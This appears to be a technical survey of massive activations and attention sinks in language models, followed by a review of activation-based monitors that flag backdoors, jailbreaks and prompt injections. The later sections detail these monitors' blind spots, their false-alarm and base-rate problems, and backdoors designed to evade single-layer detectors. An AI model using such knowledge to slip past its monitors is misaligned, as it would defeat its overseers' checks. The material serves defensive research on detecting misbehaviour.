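One could test dimension 1512 directly by zeroing the 131,072 weights that write to it in all 32 output matrices, about 0.002% of the model. The controls would be other dimensions chosen at random and equally large weights scattered across different dimensions, as in the BERT experiment. Measuring the size of the whole stream before and after would show whether any effect came through normalisation.

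## Massive activations and attention sinks

The extreme values in dimensions 1415 and 2533 of LLaMA-2-7B are massive activations, residual stream values that are far larger than all the others and appear at only a few tokens and in a few dimensions. Researchers understand them much better than the large weights that write to the model's dimension 1512, which have no clear explanation yet. Tokens with massive activations are often attention sinks, which receive a large share of many heads' attention regardless of the text's content. The most common sink is the first token.

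### Detection

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, look for an MLP block whose largest output value for the first token is above 100 and more than ten times the median size. The limit of 100 is harder to meet, since the largest of 2,048 normally distributed values is already about five times the median size. But whether a block passes a fixed limit depends partly on the general scale of the model's activations.

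For sinks, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, use the average attention that token $k$ receives in a text of $T$ tokens:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_{tk}$$

Here $A$ is the head's attention pattern. A head has a sink if $\alpha_k$ is above 0.3 for some token in the first half of a 64-token text. If a head spread its attention evenly over the available tokens, the first token would score only 0.07. The model's sink ratio is the share of its heads that have a sink.

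Sun and colleagues list five properties of massive activations that recur across models:

- They appear only in intermediate layers.
- They appear in very few dimensions, such as 788, 1384 and 4062 in Llama 3 8B.
- Those dimensions become extreme together.
- The ratios between their values are almost fixed.
- They appear at very few tokens.

Whether a token develops massive activations depends more on its position than on its meaning. When Sun and colleagues placed each token in the vocabulary at the start of a text, 98.4% to 99.9% of them developed massive activations, depending on the model. The same tokens rarely did so later in a text. Most of the exceptions were characters from scripts that are rare in the training data.

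Punctuation, line breaks and function words such as "the" and "of" can also become sinks. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) found that the largest activation values are less reliable for locating sinks in models that replace some attention layers with linear attention, which takes less compute. The token with the largest value changes more often between layers in these models, so the study also used the attention each token receives.

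### From an early MLP block to a sink

A token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the first token gives all its attention to itself. Each head therefore applies the same fixed matrix to the first token in every text. Sun and colleagues argue that in early layers these matrices turn almost any first token towards one direction, $s$. Full stops and line breaks can also reach $s$ because in early heads they attend mostly to themselves.

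An MLP block then amplifies whatever lies along $s$. In Llama models, the block computes

$$y = W_{\text{down}}\big(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}h) \odot W_{\text{up}}h\big)$$

where $h$ is the token's normalised vector and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. Since the block multiplies two readings of the same vector, its output can grow with the square of its input. For the affected dimensions of Llama 2 7B, Sun and colleagues approximate the output as

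$$y_k \approx \lambda_k (s^\top h)^2 = \lambda_k\, d \cos^2\theta$$

Here $\lambda_k$ is the strength of the effect in dimension $k$, $d$ is the width of the residual stream (4,096), and $\theta$ is the angle between $h$ and $s$. By this formula, a token whose $h$ points exactly along $s$ produces an output 4,096 times as large as the average for random directions.

The formula explains four of the five properties. Few dimensions have a large $\lambda_k$, and few tokens point along $s$. The affected dimensions share nearly the same $s$, so they become extreme together, in ratios set by their $\lambda_k$. The weights support this account. For each affected dimension, Sun and colleagues combined the block's weights into a matrix that describes the squared effect, and found one direction far stronger than the rest, which they did not find for other dimensions.

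The remaining property, the restriction to intermediate layers, comes from the residual stream. In Llama 2 7B, the MLP block in the second of 32 layers writes the extreme values, and the one in the 31st layer cancels them by adding similar values of opposite sign. In Qwen3 8B, the values appear in the seventh of 36 layers and disappear in the last two. The blocks in between add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to these dimensions, so the extreme values persist.

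Before each attention block, normalisation rescales the vector to a fixed length:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

Suppose one of a token's 4,096 values is 2,000 and the others are about 1. After normalisation, the large value becomes 64 and the others about 0.03, so almost nothing specific to the token remains. The ratios between the extreme values are also nearly fixed across tokens, so different tokens with these values end up with almost the same vector. In Llama 2 7B, Sun and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between such tokens varied before the early MLP block and was close to 1 after it.

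If a token's vector is nearly constant, its key in a given head is nearly constant too. If the queries from ordinary tokens lie close to that key, the token becomes a sink for that head. The direct evidence for this second step is thinner, because Sun and colleagues illustrate it with a plot of queries and keys for just one head with a sink and one without. Their training experiments offer some indirect support. A head needs enough dimensions to separate the sink's key from ordinary keys, and enlarging heads from 8 to 128 dimensions while keeping the total number of attention dimensions constant raised the sink ratio from 11% to 46%.

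### One layer, or several

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, also trace massive activations to an early layer, but they attribute more of the effect to normalisation. In the seventh layer of Qwen3-4B, the normalisation gains just before the MLP block amplify the first token much more than other tokens, and the MLP block amplifies it further.

Shi and colleagues removed each component of this layer in turn. Without the normalisation step, the massive activation still appeared but was much smaller. Without the MLP block, it still appeared in the middle of the network, then faded in deeper layers. The second result is hard to reconcile with their claim that massive activations emerge only in this layer, because it means other components can produce them too.

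The papers report the same layer for some models, such as Qwen3 8B, where Sun and colleagues and Shi and colleagues both give the seventh. But Shi and colleagues give the sixth layer for Llama 3.1 8B, while Mao and colleagues give the second for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B. Fine-tuning seems unlikely to move the origin by four layers, so the difference may come from the criterion. Mao and colleagues look for a single extreme value in an MLP output, and Shi and colleagues look for a jump in the length of the whole vector.

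### The proposed gating dimension

In October 2026, Mao and colleagues challenged the squared formula. Sun and colleagues had derived it by assuming that SiLU leaves its input almost unchanged for tokens that develop massive activations. To test this, Mao and colleagues compared the input and output of SiLU for the first token in six models. If the assumption held, the cosine similarity between the two and the ratio of their lengths would both be close to 1.

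| Model | Layer | Proposed gating dimension | Cosine similarity | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 2nd | 310 (high) | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 2nd | 717 (high) | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2nd | 894 (high) | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 3rd | 2 (low) | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| QwQ-32B | 5th | 4626 (low) | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2nd | 1395 (low) | 0.23 | 0.16 |

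They conclude that only LLaMA-2-7B comes close. They propose instead that a single dimension of the MLP block's input controls whether massive activations appear. A very high value in this dimension triggers them in some models, and a very low value does so in others.

In LLaMA-3.2-1B, this is dimension 894. In one example, the first token had a value of 8.8 there, and its other values were all below 2 in magnitude. Later tokens had values between −0.8 and 1.0 in dimension 894. Mao and colleagues also gave the block random inputs. The output became extreme when they put the largest input value in dimension 894, but not when they put it in dimension 0 or 1742.

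They proved that if one input dimension has a very large value $x$, the output approaches

$$y \approx x^2 \sum_j \alpha_j\, \omega_j$$

Here $\omega_j$ is the direction that neuron $j$ writes, and $\alpha_j$ is large if the neuron both reads the input dimension strongly and writes strongly. For dimension 894, neuron 1417 accounts for 99.98% of the sum of the squared $\alpha_j$. The direction it writes is concentrated in the dimensions with massive activations.

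The two explanations are more alike than the dispute suggests. The output grows with the square of the input in both, and a gating dimension could be a trigger direction that lies almost along one axis. The table covers all of a block's neurons, but very few of them produce the extreme values. SiLU turns 5 into 4.97 and −5 into −0.03, so it can leave those few neurons almost unchanged while reducing many others to nearly zero, which would lower both measures. The results therefore contradict the assumption for the block as a whole, but not necessarily for the neurons that produce massive activations.

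Mao and colleagues also varied the first token's value in dimension 894 and measured the attention it received in the next layer, averaged over heads and tokens. Normally it received 0.89. This hardly changed until they lowered the value below −2.5, and it dropped to 0.46 at −7.5. Later tokens in their example had values close to zero in this dimension and no massive activations, so if dimension 894 alone determined the massive activation, setting the first token's value to zero should have removed it and weakened the sink. The first token's other dimensions probably help keep the decisive neuron active, and only a strongly negative value overrides them.

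It is also unclear how much of the sink is left at 0.46, because attention spread evenly across tokens would give the first token an average of 0.46 in a five-token text and 0.29 in a ten-token one.

### Separating massive activations from sinks

To find out which parts of the mechanism are necessary, Sun and colleagues trained a Llama-style model with 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens. They then repeated the training with one change at a time:

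| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| As above, but with input normalisation only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| A function that squashes each value separately, instead of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Attention blocks instead of MLP blocks | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |
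| A gate on each head that depends on the current vector | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| A gate on each head with a fixed learned value | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Training only on predictions from position 1,024 onwards | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Changes to normalisation greatly reduced massive activations but left plenty of sinks. Training only on later positions increased the largest activation tenfold and reduced the sink ratio to 13%. The two phenomena can therefore exist separately, even though one produces the other in standard models. MLP blocks are the usual source of massive activations but not the only possible one, since the model without them also developed large values gradually over many layers.

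### Whether sinks let a head do nothing

A head's attention shares must add up to one, so the head must attend to something even when no token is relevant. In that case, it can give nearly all its attention to a sink. If the sink's normalised vector is always the same, the head adds nearly the same vector to the stream regardless of the text. If the head's value weights also make that vector small, the head adds almost nothing.

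The gates provide the best evidence for this explanation. A gate that depends on the current vector can turn a head down when its output isn't useful, and a model with such gates on every head formed few sinks. Sinks remained common with fixed gates, which can't respond to the text. When all heads shared one adjustable gate, the sink ratio fell between the two, at 31%. This makes sense if heads need to switch off at different times.

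Sun and colleagues also argue that sinks help heads concentrate on nearby words by absorbing attention that would otherwise go to distant ones. As evidence, they report that sinks became much rarer when they trained models only on predictions from position 1,024 onwards. But they measured the sink ratio on texts of 64 tokens, so they tested these models at positions where training had never required a prediction. Measuring the ratio on longer texts would show whether the heads had stopped using sinks.

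Models trained without many sinks or very large activations seem to lose little. A model with an adjustable gate on each head had the same perplexity as the original. However, perplexity on web text is a narrow test, and these experiments did not measure reasoning or the use of long documents. Better-trained models tended to have more sinks; doubling the training data, for example, raised the sink ratio from 46% to 63%. Sinks may therefore be a useful solution for standard transformers, even if gates can replace them.

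### Removing them after training

A finished model can depend heavily on massive activations even if a model trained differently would not need them. Shi and colleagues removed some dimensions of the first token's vector before it entered the attention blocks of a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B. They compared three ways of choosing the dimensions on two multiple-choice tests:

| Dimensions removed | PIQA (chance 50%) | ARC-C (chance 25%) |
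|---|---|---|
| None | 80.3% | 86.7% |
| Largest normalisation gains | 81.0% | 87.5% |
| Random | 56.0% | 57.5% |
| Largest activations | 49.2% | 29.1% |

Removing the largest activations lowered the model's scores almost to the level of guessing. Removing the dimensions with the largest gains slightly improved both scores, and Shi and colleagues present this as a way to make models better. But the benefit is inconsistent, since all five test scores fell slightly when they applied the method to a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without further training.

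Removing the first token's entire vector lowered Qwen3-4B's average score over five tests from 64.4% to 37.9%. Fine-tuning the model with the vector already removed brought the average back up to 62.2%. The model evidently relied on the first token, but it learned to work without most of what the token provided.

Adding gates during fine-tuning did not work as well as training with them from the start. When Shi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B with added gates, it scored 49.5% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, compared with 53.6% after ordinary fine-tuning.

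Removing individual heads usually does less harm. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) found that in the deeper layers of Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, the more attention a head gave to the first token, the less removing it affected MMLU scores. This fits the idea that such heads are often inactive. But the test removed one head at a time, so it would miss backup heads, which take over when other heads are removed.

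### When most heads attend to the first token

Xu reports that 43–78% of heads attend mainly to the first token in models with about a billion parameters. A more detailed count in Xu's *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) gives somewhat higher figures: 58% in Pythia 1B, 76% in OLMoE 1B-7B and 81% in OLMo 1B. In a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters, Xu found a share of only 20%. *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (2026) cites Gu and colleagues, who found sinks at the first token in over 70% of heads.

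"Mainly" is loose here. Xu sorts heads into six types, including first-token, induction and previous-token heads, and gives each head the type for which its selectivity is highest, provided that selectivity is at least 30. In a 256-token text, a head can therefore count as a first-token head with only 12% of its attention on the first token, if it scores lower on the other five types.

None of the three models had a first-token head in its first two layers at any stage of training, and Pythia had none in its first four. Massive activations may explain this, because a head can use one as a sink only after an earlier block has written it. If so, Pythia's massive activations should first appear around the fourth layer. Xu instead proposes that sinks form only after the stream has mixed information from several tokens.

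First-token heads can also form late. In OLMo, their share jumped from 7% after 117 billion training tokens to 70% after 264 billion, long after induction heads had appeared at about 23 billion. In Pythia and OLMoE, the share rose gradually. Once a head became a first-token head, it stayed one. Some early induction heads turned into first-token heads, after which removing them no longer affected induction.

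Because so many heads attend to the first token, a search that gives each head only one label can miss a head's second role. In Pythia 410M, head 11.14 attends to the first token with a selectivity of 287 and to induction targets with a selectivity of 124. It is therefore labeled "first-token", but removing it alone cut induction performance in half. Xu solved this problem by testing every head for induction regardless of its label. The tests found 11 induction heads, and removing all of them eliminated induction.

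The opposite mistake is to select a first-token head because some of its remaining attention happens to reach the target. Xu did this when looking for the heads that match people to cities in Pythia 1B, where four of the five selected heads were first-token heads. All five gave the correct city only 1.2 to 1.4 times as much attention as the wrong one. Comparing attention to the two cities directly would have been a better way to find heads that tell them apart. But excluding all first-token heads is risky because some of them contribute to the task, as Xu's results for OLMo showed.

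First-token heads also weaken the usual control for ablation, which is to remove random heads. Xu removed five heads that attend to the starting year in the greater-than task, which lowered Pythia 1B's accuracy by 69 points. Removing random heads from the same layers had no effect, but 35 of the 40 heads in those layers were first-token heads by Xu's later count, so most of the random heads may have been inactive on this task. The comparison therefore shows that the selected heads were active and that the task needed them, but not that they were specific to it. A stricter control would remove random heads that give a similar share of their attention to the first token, or that add similarly large vectors to the stream.

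Sinks can also distort comparisons between whole attention patterns, so Katzy and colleagues had to put attention weights on a logarithmic scale before training their autoencoder. To find a particular type of head, one could instead leave out the first token and rescale the remaining attention to sum to one. This would reveal weak secondary patterns, but it would also magnify noise in heads with nearly all their attention on the sink.

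## Flagging inputs whose path through the layers is abnormal

Massive activations are a normal part of how many models work. A different kind of anomaly occurs when a model processes most inputs in a regular way, but one input's representation changes unusually from layer to layer. If unusual paths tend to accompany misbehaviour, a monitor could flag the input before the model writes its answer.

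To build most detectors of this kind, researchers record the model's activations on normal inputs and summarise how they look at each layer or how they change between layers. The detector then flags a new input if its summary is further than a set threshold from the normal average. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) used an early version of this method, in which the summary was a list of outputs from probes trained on each layer.

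### Mahalanobis distance

Some activations vary much more than others, so the detector needs a distance that takes normal variation into account. The diagonal Mahalanobis distance divides each deviation from the average $\mu_i$ by the standard deviation $\sigma_i$:

$$D(x) = \sqrt{\sum_i \Big(\frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}\Big)^2}$$

Suppose two numbers describe each input. On normal inputs, the first averages 10 with a standard deviation of 5, and the second averages 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. An input with the values (15, 2) has a distance of 1, while (10, 4) has a distance of 4. The second input is closer to the average in straight-line distance, but it is much more unusual.

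The full Mahalanobis distance also accounts for correlations between the numbers. If the two numbers have a correlation of 0.8, an input one standard deviation above average on both has a distance of 1.05. An input one standard deviation above average on the first and one below on the second has a distance of 3.2, because the two rarely move in opposite directions. The diagonal version gives 1.41 for both inputs.

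### Layerwise convergence fingerprints

In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pham and Sun (2026) tested one detector on backdoors, jailbreaks and prompt injections. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears in the input. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training, and a prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the model has to process, such as an email.

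Min and colleagues assume that a token's vector changes smoothly from layer to layer on normal inputs and jumps abruptly when an input causes misbehaviour. Their detector works in four steps:

1. Run 200 normal prompts through the model. At the last token of each prompt, record the change across every layer, $\delta_\ell = h_{\ell+1} - h_\ell$. This is what the layer adds to the residual stream.
2. Calculate the diagonal Mahalanobis distance of each change from that layer's average change.
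3. Put the layers' distances on a common scale and combine them into one score with the full Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for correlations between layers.
4. Set the threshold at the score that 10% of the normal prompts exceed. To score each prompt, estimate the correlations in step 3 from the other 199.

The procedure requires less regularity than Min and colleagues assume. It compares each layer only with the same layer on other inputs, so the changes from layer to layer must be consistent across inputs but need not be smooth. The phases of depth seen in language models, where some layers change the stream far more than others, should therefore not cause false alarms.

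The detector adds less than 0.1% to the running time, but it needs access to the model's internal activations. Min and colleagues tested 14 backdoors and three types of jailbreak on each of four models:

| Model | Backdoor attacks that got through | False alarms in backdoor tests | Jailbreaks flagged, by type | Plain harmful requests flagged | False alarms in jailbreak tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
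| Llama-3-8B | 9.4% | 12.4% | 62–92% | 27% | 13.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | 15.2% | 85–100% | 65% | 16.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.7% | 14.8% | 94–100% | 61% | 17.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 6.8% | 15.6% | 99–100% | 92% | 22.0% |

For Llama and the larger Qwen model, Min and colleagues emphasise lower averages of 4.2% and 1.3%. These exclude one backdoor per model, for which about 77% of attacks got through, because the models also misbehaved on normal inputs. That is defensible, since ordinary testing might well expose such a model, but the averages over all 14 backdoors are a fairer measure of the detector on its own.

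The detector flagged every prompt injection made of ordinary text, with false-alarm rates of 13–19%. It also flagged all code injected into emails for all four models, but when the task was to answer questions about code, it flagged only 43% of injected code for Llama. Code is unusual in emails but normal in questions about code, so the detector seems to respond to how out of place the text is rather than how harmful it is.

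Average false-alarm rates exceed the 10% target in every model. Min and colleagues attribute this to random variation from using only 200 prompts, but that would typically shift the rate about 2 percentage points up or down. A more likely cause is that the averages and standard deviations in step 2 come from the same prompts that set the threshold. Those prompts will look slightly more normal than new ones, which makes the threshold too low.

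### Whether the whole path matters

Min and colleagues also tested a version that uses only the third-from-last layer. On Qwen2.5-7B, it missed 14.2% of backdoor attacks, compared with 0.9% for the version that uses all layers. On the other three models, the two versions' miss rates differed by at most 1.4 points, and the single-layer version gave fewer false alarms. The evidence that a detector needs the whole path comes mostly from one model, although nobody could have known in advance which model that would be.

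Using all the layers also makes the detector harder to evade. Min and colleagues tested it on three Llama backdoors designed to avoid detection. At the strongest setting, the single-layer version missed at least 90% of attacks, while the all-layer version missed 4%, 16.5% and 76.5%, depending on the backdoor.

They also propose that jailbreaks cause the largest deviations in early layers, prompt injections in middle layers and backdoors in later ones. This would usefully link types of anomaly to stages of processing, but their detailed results don't consistently fit the pattern. For injections of ordinary text, the largest deviation was in a late layer in four of the eight combinations of model and task. Llama's backdoors were most often easiest to detect in its middle layers.

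### Hidden-state forensics

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer*, developed a method that needs examples of both normal and abnormal behaviour. For every attention and MLP block, they average the activations over each group of examples and calculate the cosine similarity between the two averages. They then train a small classifier on the activations of the blocks with the lowest similarity, often the bottom quarter or half. Each threat has its own classifier, trained on labelled examples. Katzy and colleagues trained theirs in a similar way to predict errors from attention patterns.

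Cosine similarity can miss a useful layer. If the normal average is (100, 1) and the abnormal average is (100, −1), their similarity is 0.9998, and the layer would rank near the bottom. But if the second number normally varies by only 0.1, that number separates the two groups perfectly. A ranking based on Mahalanobis distance would detect this difference.

Zhou and colleagues tested a simple version of their method that only counts active neurons. Its average accuracy was 97% for jailbreaks, 92% for backdoors and 83% for hallucinations (false answers). A version that uses the full activations did better, with over 99% on backdoors. The versions added 5–12% to the running time of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and under 2% for a 70-billion-parameter model.

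Labels help most when the abnormal inputs are not obviously strange. Min and colleagues compared their detector with LLMScan, which learns from labelled attacks. They used the AUROC, the probability that a random abnormal input scores higher than a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance. On plain harmful requests to Llama, LLMScan scored 0.99 and their detector scored 0.65. The activations evidently contained the relevant information, but measuring distance from the average mostly failed to detect it.

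A classifier trained on labelled examples may learn what those examples have in common and fail on new ones. Zhou and colleagues tested their jailbreak classifiers on two unfamiliar collections of jailbreaks, and the full version still detected 91–100%. *False Sense of Security* (2025), however, found that similar classifiers were more than 98% accurate on familiar data but lost 15 to 99 percentage points on unfamiliar data. The results may differ because some new collections resemble the training data more than others, so success on a new collection does not guarantee success on a new type of attack. *TrajGuard* (2026) measures the Mahalanobis distance to both normal and malicious examples, so it also requires a collection of known attacks.

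### Harmless inputs that look strange

A detector trained only on normal inputs may flag anything unfamiliar. Min and colleagues found that calibration on general instructions did not carry over to emails or questions about code, so they had to recalibrate for each use. Their normal test prompts were the same kind as the calibration prompts, so the false-alarm rates in the table are weak evidence of how often the detector would flag unfamiliar but harmless requests. Harmless prompts with equally odd wording would be a good control for the jailbreak tests.

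In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) combined a safety classifier with the Mahalanobis distance of a model's final-layer activations, and set the threshold so that only 1% of ordinary safe conversations exceeded it. The combined monitor flagged 98.4% of safe conversations translated into Swahili, while the safety classifier alone flagged none.

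Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the normal examples reduced the rate to 7.6%, which is still well above the intended 1%. Feng and colleagues see this reduction as evidence that developers can easily remove such false alarms. That is true for kinds of input developers already know about, but users will keep producing new kinds.

### Abnormal inputs that look ordinary

The same monitor missed many real failures. Feng and colleagues kept seven types of misbehaviour out of its training data, and on average it detected 44.8% of those examples, compared with 38.8% for the classifier alone. It caught only 1.8% of conversations in which a model wrote insecure code. The Swahili and insecure-code results show that distance from the norm can be a poor measure of harm. But this monitor used only the final layer, so a layerwise detector might do better.

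In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested detectors that use many layers. They trained models to answer correctly when a prompt contained names from one set and to use a faulty rule when it contained names from another. The detectors were trained only on easy questions with names from the first set, then tested on whether they could detect the faulty rule on harder questions.

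On Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUROC across detectors was 0.93 for addition and 0.97 for squaring numbers, but only 0.53 for judging sentiment and 0.49 for questions about population. The detectors failed on the last two tasks even though the model had learned to behave differently on all four. A different detector would probably not have helped much, because scores from the Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 and 0.99 with those from two other activation-based methods across tasks and layers.

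Hallucinations are another weak point. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Min and colleagues' detector had an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.58. A question that a model will answer wrongly may not look unusual before the model answers. Zhou and colleagues' full method averaged 68% accuracy on the same benchmark, but their test was easier because they gave the model each question together with a true or a false answer.

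### When abnormal inputs are rare

Even a detector with good detection and false-alarm rates can produce mostly false alarms if abnormal inputs are rare. If a share $p$ of inputs is abnormal, the detection rate is $d$ and the false-alarm rate is $f$, the share of flags that are correct is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{d\,p}{d\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

Suppose 1 input in 10,000 is abnormal, and a detector flags 95% of abnormal inputs and 1% of normal ones. Out of a million inputs, 100 are abnormal and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 normal inputs. Of the 10,094 flags, 95 are correct, or about 1 in 100.

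Min and colleagues' detector typically has a false-alarm rate of 15%. At that rate, only about 1 flag in 1,500 would be correct, even with a detection rate of 99%. They propose withholding the model's answer whenever the detector flags an input, which would block about one ordinary request in seven.

Published figures often assume that attacks are much more common than they are in practice. *StepShield* (2026) calculates that 60% of flags from one monitor of AI agents are correct on a test set where 8.1% of cases are bad. The monitor catches 95.4% of bad cases and wrongly flags 5.6% of harmless ones. If 1 case in 10,000 were bad, only about 1 flag in 600 would be correct. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) found that precision depended as much on the mix of harmless cases as on how rare attacks were. When 2% of cases were attacks, one detector with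 a respectable AUROC of 0.88 gave 12 false alerts for every true one.

For half the flags to be correct in the 1-in-10,000 example, the false-alarm rate would have to be below about 1 in 10,500. Calibrating a threshold to that rate directly would take tens of thousands of normal inputs, because a sample of 200 is far too small to measure a rate that low. Zhou and colleagues' jailbreak tests used 100 normal prompts, which is too few to distinguish a false-alarm rate of 1% from one of 0.01%.

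A detector with low precision can still be a useful first filter. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, a slower, more accurate check would have to examine only about 1% of inputs, which would include 95% of the abnormal ones.

### What a flag means

A flag shows that an input's activations differ from those of the calibration examples, but not that the model will misbehave. Min and colleagues counted a jailbreak as detected if the detector flagged the prompt, even if the model would have refused the request.

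A flag also doesn't show that the model used an abnormal computation. Johnston and colleagues' detectors did about as well when the faulty rule happened to give the right answer as when it gave a wrong one. They may have detected the faulty rule itself, or they may have reacted to the names in the inputs. When Johnston and colleagues increased the variety of names, so that a detector could no longer rely on one familiar name, the scores fell or failed to improve on every task but one.

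Scores for individual layers roughly show where the deviation is large, but they don't identify the attention head or MLP block that caused it. If a head in layer 5 writes something unusual, later layers receive an unusual input and may deviate more than layer 5 does, even if they are working normally. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not explain the causes of abnormal activations at this level of detail.

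Min and colleagues' prompt injections would be useful for finding the cause, because each has a matching version without the injected text. Researchers could replace one component's output at the last token with its value from the clean version and check whether the model stops following the injected instruction. If the anomaly score returns to normal but the model still follows the instruction, the detector has picked up a side effect of the injection rather than what makes the model follow it.
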